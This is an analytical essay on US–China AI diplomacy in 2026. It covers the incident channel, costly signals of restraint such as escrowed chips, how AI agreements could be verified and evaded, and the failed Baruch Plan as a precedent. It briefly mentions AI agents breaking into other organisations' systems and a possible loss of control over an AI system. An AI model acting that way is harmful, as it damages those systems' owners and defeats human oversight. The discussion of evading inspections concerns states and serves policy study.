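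The best-known crisis hotline is the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It used teleprinters, which gave both sides time to translate and think. A hotline only helps if officials answer it, and China has been less willing to use such links in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

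Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with what he calls "selective sharing", in which the governments discuss limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This would let officials learn whom to call and how the other side uses words such as "incident" before an emergency. It would not help with an intrusion that was still under way.

### Why the two governments returned to talks

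Fear of AI is the most obvious explanation for the commitments. Chow reports that concern about AI had grown at high levels in both countries after Mythos, and the commitments followed the year's events fairly closely. In May the two governments agreed only to talk. By September, after American AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, they had added a channel for incidents. A general wish for better relations would not have led them to add that channel.

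The main evidence against this explanation is that Trump was calling the danger a hoax less than two weeks before he agreed to the channel. But Bessent did much of the negotiating, and he could do that without Trump being afraid, as long as Trump did not object. Former American officials also don't all see the talks as a response to shared danger. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the embassy in Beijing, argued in July that talking shows the United States where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable. Chinese negotiators have presumably realized that they can learn the same things about American AI.

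Kyle Chan thinks Trump can approve such talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Trump's remarks after Shenzhen fit this view. He said that America was leading and China was second, and added, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and only 3 per cent by early October. If the actual lead had made talks possible, they should have become harder as it shrank. Trump's belief in the lead may still have mattered, since he can be confident even when benchmarks show it shrinking.

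Beijing had reasons to agree to talks that had little to do with American confidence. China had asked for cooperation on AI when Washington was not interested, and it gains status from talks in which it appears as one of two leading powers. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want both countries to manage the risks while it kept its technological advantage. Beijing can agree to manage the risks without accepting that the United States should keep its advantage.

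Trade bargaining explains how the talks were organised. Bessent is a finance minister, and economic officials prepared the September agreement alongside a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Both governments wanted the visit to look successful, and a promise to talk about AI was easier to make than a concession on chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said the two sides might prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, because AI and chip controls were more contentious. His remark is some evidence against the idea that AI was merely a convenient subject. And if Washington had been using AI as leverage in the trade talks, it would probably have delayed its data-centre rule until after Shenzhen.

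The two presidents also like to deal with each other directly. By late September they had met three times and spoken by phone five times since Trump's return to office, according to Wang. In November Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, Ng reports.

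The friendship between Trump and Xi created occasions to discuss AI, but Biden and Xi had achieved much the same without one. Their summits in Woodside and Lima each produced a sentence on AI. The work between summits failed in 2024, when officials had to turn a sentence into regular talks. Fear seems to best explain why the governments chose AI incidents as a subject in 2026, while trade and personal diplomacy seem to best explain why they could announce something so quickly. Neither a trade deal nor a friendship gives officials much reason to continue the work after a summit ends.

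### The G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade is the most urgent issue, because the truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree on common AI safety standards at their next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. Both the United States and China would have to approve. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report, expects Burnham to avoid any major move in Miami and begin with private talks.

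The end of the trade truce could show how much the AI talks depend on trade. If the two governments let the truce lapse but still staff the channel and hold their next exchange, they probably value the talks apart from trade. But they could cancel the exchange over tariffs or chips, as China suspended military contacts over Taiwan in 2022. The channel may then be closed the next time an AI agent crosses a border.

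## Proposals to make restraint credible

Shared fear of AI makes joint restraint more attractive, but a government may still race if it cannot tell whether its rival has stopped. In the harsher version of Katzke and Futerman's figures, a state had to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before it made sense to do the same. The US–China talks have not addressed this problem, because neither government has agreed to a limit on development that the other would want to check.

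Researchers have suggested two ways for a state to make its restraint more credible. It can try to show that it would not use a lead in AI to overpower others, or it can let others check what it is building.

### Reassuring a rival that is behind

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The United States would remain free to build such AI. Convincing its rivals would serve its own interests, because a rival that expects to be overpowered might attack first, and even a war that the United States won would probably do it great harm. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for victory over the Soviet Union.

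Complete reassurance may not be necessary. Suppose Beijing rates being overpowered as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 40. It would then attack if it put the chance of being overpowered above 40 per cent. With invented figures, Beijing might believe that there is:

- a 60 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage;
- an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get it, if it is possible;
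- a 90 per cent chance that the United States would use it against China.

Multiplied together, these give 43 per cent, so Beijing would attack. If an American measure cut Beijing's estimate of hostile intent from 90 to 70 per cent, the total would fall to 34 per cent and Beijing would wait. But rapid progress in AI might convince Beijing that there was a 95 per cent chance that a decisive advantage was possible, and a 95 per cent chance of an American victory. Its estimate of hostile intent would then have to fall below 44 per cent to prevent a war. A measure that reassures China today could therefore be much too weak in a few years.

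### Why a promise is not enough

A government that planned to conquer its rivals would still promise restraint, because the promise requires no sacrifice. A *costly signal* is an act that would require too great a sacrifice from such a government. Theorists of international relations usually study signals of resolve, such as mobilising troops. Mobilisation shows that a state may really fight, because a state that was bluffing would rather avoid the expense.

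It is harder to signal restraint this way. Suppose the United States spent $50 billion on a useless monument to prove its good faith. An aggressive government would gladly pay, because being left alone for a few years would let it dominate everyone else. Patell and Guest conclude that the cost has to depend on what the state does later. They adapt four kinds of costly signal to AI and add a more drastic option:

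| Measure | How it works | Would it reassure a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The state pays a price if it breaks its word, such as anger at home and abroad | Only if the price exceeds the gain from dominance |
| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | No, an aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | The state keeps paying, whatever it does | No, for the same reason |
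| Reducible cost | The state pays now and recovers the money if it keeps its word | Possibly, if the sum is large enough |
| Foreclosure guarantee | The state makes it impossible for itself to overpower others | Yes, but nobody knows how to prove it |

In the simplest model, tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking a commitment is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from dominance. Peaceful and aggressive governments would then both make the commitment and keep it, so a rival could rely on it without knowing which kind of government it faced.

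Powerful AI makes such a penalty hard to design. A sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift* problem. Countries also get new leaders, or their leaders change their minds as they get closer to dominance, which Patell and Guest call the *type shift* problem.

They suggest several steps the United States could take soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution, and Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations. These steps alone would do little to reassure a suspicious government. Developers cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably, and the Trump administration maintains that its air strikes on Iran's nuclear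 programme in 2025 did not need congressional approval. New rules for AI weapons might even alarm rivals, who could take them as a sign that such weapons are coming.

### Chips abroad as a pledge

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its word. If this were money, the United States would eventually want it back, and could attack the day after it was repaid. Chips would be better, because American companies could leave them in another country indefinitely and use them over the internet.

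Suppose American companies keep $300 billion worth of AI chips in a neutral country. The host agrees to destroy them if the United States uses AI to threaten another state's survival, and has an 80 per cent chance of doing so in time. An American government that made such a threat would expect to lose $240 billion worth of chips. If it valued dominance at $200 billion, that expected loss would deter it. If AI had raised the value of dominance to $2 trillion, the chips would have to be worth more than $2.5 trillion to deter it.

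The United States would take serious risks even if it kept its word. The host's spies would have physical access to chips that run American models, and the host could falsely accuse the United States of cheating and seize the chips. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much control today. In November 2026 Trump said he would not even let American companies build data centres abroad.

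A suspicious rival could still doubt several things:

- whether the United States had enough chips at home to manage without those abroad;
- whether American laboratories had already used the chips to design the weapons they needed;
- whether the host would really destroy them, with American forces threatening it;
- whether American forces could capture them at the moment they attacked the rival.

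The last of these would at least make an attack harder, because the United States would have to hit two countries at once. The pledge would also bind the next president, who might ignore a predecessor's promise. But the doubt about chips at home shows that a pledge also needs verification. China would have to know roughly how many chips the United States owned and what it was doing with them.

### What inspectors would check

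Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that it has no undeclared uses. In practice they would have to look at four things:

| Subject | Question | Possible checks | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Does the state have any it has not declared? | Sales records, satellite images, intelligence | Most of the tools, though smuggled chips leave few records |
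| Data centres | Do the declared jobs account for all the computing? | Power meters, and devices that read traffic between chips | Suitable devices still need development and testing |
| Training runs | Did the developer train the declared model under the agreed rules? | Repeating parts of the training, and testing the model | Useful security features on some leading chips, but no neutral place to run the tests |
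| Research | Is anyone developing forbidden methods? | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | All of these, but nobody knows how well they would work |

Governments and companies will not let a rival's inspectors read their code or copy their models. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, describe a way round this:

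1. Both governments inspect the hardware in the developer's data centre and keep it under constant watch.
2. During training, the hardware produces a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters that fixes what the data are without revealing them.
3. The developer later sends its model, code and data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitment and run tests that the developer has not seen.
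5. The inspectors learn only whether the model passed.

A developer that secretly trained a forbidden model could not submit a harmless one instead, because it would not match the commitment.

Harack and colleagues think governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chips might take only months to build, but new features inside the chips would take years. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival might suspect a hidden back door. Baker and colleagues warn that states could get round most technical checks until researchers improve them considerably. Miles Brundage helped write both reports, so their cautious optimism does not come from fully independent groups.

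Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about weapons. They expect checks on AI in mobile weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, because armed forces will not let rivals examine the weapons. The rule on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent announced after Shenzhen is therefore among the hardest to verify.

Even in a data centre, a small measurement error could hide a whole training run. A site with 100,000 chips can do 9 million chip-days of work in 90 days. If inspectors can measure this only to within 2 per cent, they could miss 180,000 chip-days. DeepSeek's main training run for V3, a model no longer close to the frontier, took about 116,000.

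Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features on the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and all six worked independently, one violation in 64 would escape detection. But the layers would not be fully independent, because whistleblowing and interviews both depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small, devoted team could evade both.

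### Why research is hardest to check

A large training run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of power, but developing a better training method may take only a few researchers and some small experiments. The checks proposed by Baker and colleagues do not cover research on that scale. Once the method exists, its inventors can copy it or remember it.

Such methods can also defeat limits on training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips three months to train. After two years, training it in the same time would take about 11,000 chips at the lower rate and only 28 at the higher one. Inspectors might find 11,000 chips, but they would have little chance of finding 28. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks restraining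 AI for more than a few months would also require some limits on research.

Inspectors could regularly interview AI researchers about their work. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. But a government with no such project would have trouble proving that it had none without opening its military laboratories to a rival.

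Automating AI R&D would remove even this advantage. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and inspectors would learn little from interviewing staff if software were doing the research. A government that sincerely gave up automated research could not prove that it had deleted the model, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, and training leaves copies on many chips.

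### Before the window closes, or after a crisis

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He sorts the possible causes by how easily governments could reverse them:

- **Almost impossible to reverse:** better algorithms, and the creation or release of a dangerous model.
- **Difficult:** the spread of chips and chip factories to more places, and a society's growing dependence on AI.
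- **Reversible:** lobbying by AI companies, and states' refusal to accept inspections.

Nobody knows exactly how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. Governments may therefore recognise the point of no return only after passing it, so Barnett wants them to prepare now by tracking chips, keeping chip-making concentrated and developing monitoring devices. AI development could continue while they did this.

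That argument would justify early action against almost any uncertain danger, so its strength depends on whether the early steps impose only a small burden. Some would burden Beijing more than Washington. Limiting chip-making to a few producers would keep China dependent on foreign suppliers, which Beijing could easily see as another attempt to hold it back. Barnett also favours renting out computing power over selling chips, because large data centres are easier to monitor. But the American rule of November 2026 limits how much overseas computing power Chinese companies can rent, which gives them more reason to acquire their own chips.

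Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that major powers will agree on much before something goes wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, they argue that Washington has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty and that Beijing cannot let outsiders inspect its models. They think rapid progress towards agreement may become possible only after a crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets or a loss of control over an AI system. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks.

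These cases show that a crisis can lead to cooperation, but not how often it does. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three main case studies to illustrate different responses, and one of them, the Covid pandemic, is mainly a warning about disjointed action. They accept that a crisis doesn't guarantee cooperation. It draws attention only briefly, and governments do best if institutions, experts and monitoring equipment are already in place. The researchers therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on unacceptable risks and giving AI safety institutes emergency powers.

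The two papers agree about preparation but have different fears about waiting. Wilkinson and colleagues worry that governments will waste the crisis, while Barnett's argument implies that the crisis itself may be what makes restraint impossible. It matters a great deal what kind of crisis comes:

- If an AI trading system crashes the stock market, governments can switch it off and negotiate with all their options intact.
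- If someone publishes a model that can automate AI research, the alarm may be just as great, but thousands of people will already have copies.
- If a Chinese agent shuts down an American power grid, Washington may decide to retaliate and speed up its own AI development.

Waiting also looks risky because verification takes time to build. If public alarm lasted a year and a full inspection system took three, a government that started work after the crisis would not finish in time. Harack and colleagues suggest that better verification can also help bring about agreement without a disaster. Towards the end of the Cold War, better ways of checking missiles widened the political options and helped make possible the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of them.

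The events of 2026 partly support the argument that crises lead to restraint. Mythos and the break-ins by AI agents frightened both governments enough to create an incident channel but not enough to limit development. A larger shock might achieve more, though the best-known attempt to control a dangerous technology followed a very large shock and still failed.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, less than a year after atomic bombs destroyed two cities, the American representative Bernard Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Few governments have faced such an obvious danger with war so fresh in their memory.

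Baruch's plan grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which American officials and their advisers had completed that March. The report rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors on the grounds that such a system offered "no prospect for security", as quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. It proposed instead that an international authority control atomic materials and the means of producing nuclear energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report recommended that this authority be at the forefront of atomic research, because mere policemen would not know enough to recognise a new threat. Inspectors of AI research would likewise struggle to recognise new threats if they only policed it.

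Washington and Moscow disagreed about three things:

- **Sequence.** The United States would keep its atomic monopoly while the authority was being set up. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the weapons instead, which would have cost the Americans their advantage at once.
- **Inspection.** The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors in return for what *you need to know about the baruch plan* calls a "pinky promise" of later American disarmament.
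- **Trust.** The Acheson–Lilienthal Report left out penalties so as not to suggest that the Americans mistrusted the Soviets. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment, which no country could veto in the Security Council, OSTI notes. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in a body where it could easily be outvoted.

The Baruch Plan talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) says in its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that support for radical control can be broad but also "tenuous and cynical". For example, a government can publicly back a plan because it expects the other side to refuse.

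The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a crisis may not be enough to produce restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared nuclear weapons, but each wanted the other to take the first risk. Modern verification might have eased their dispute over inspection by revealing less to inspectors, but it would not have settled who should disarm first. A pledge like the one Patell and Guest describe is meant to address this problem, but in 1946 the United States probably had nothing to pledge that was worth as much as its atomic monopoly.

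An agreement on AI could fail in the same way. If the United States and China stopped large training runs tomorrow, American companies would keep the best models and China would have to stay behind, much as the Soviet Union would have. Negotiators could instead set the limit at the level of the best American model and let China catch up, though the United States would then give up its lead. That lead is much smaller than the gap between having atomic bombs and not having them, so this concession should be easier to make than disarmament was in 1946.

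Some restraint was still possible after the Soviet test of 1949. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, though with much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted, and Washington and Moscow later accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. They could do this because warheads and missiles are objects that inspectors can count. If governments miss their chance to restrain AI, they may have to control models that anyone with a few chips can copy and run.
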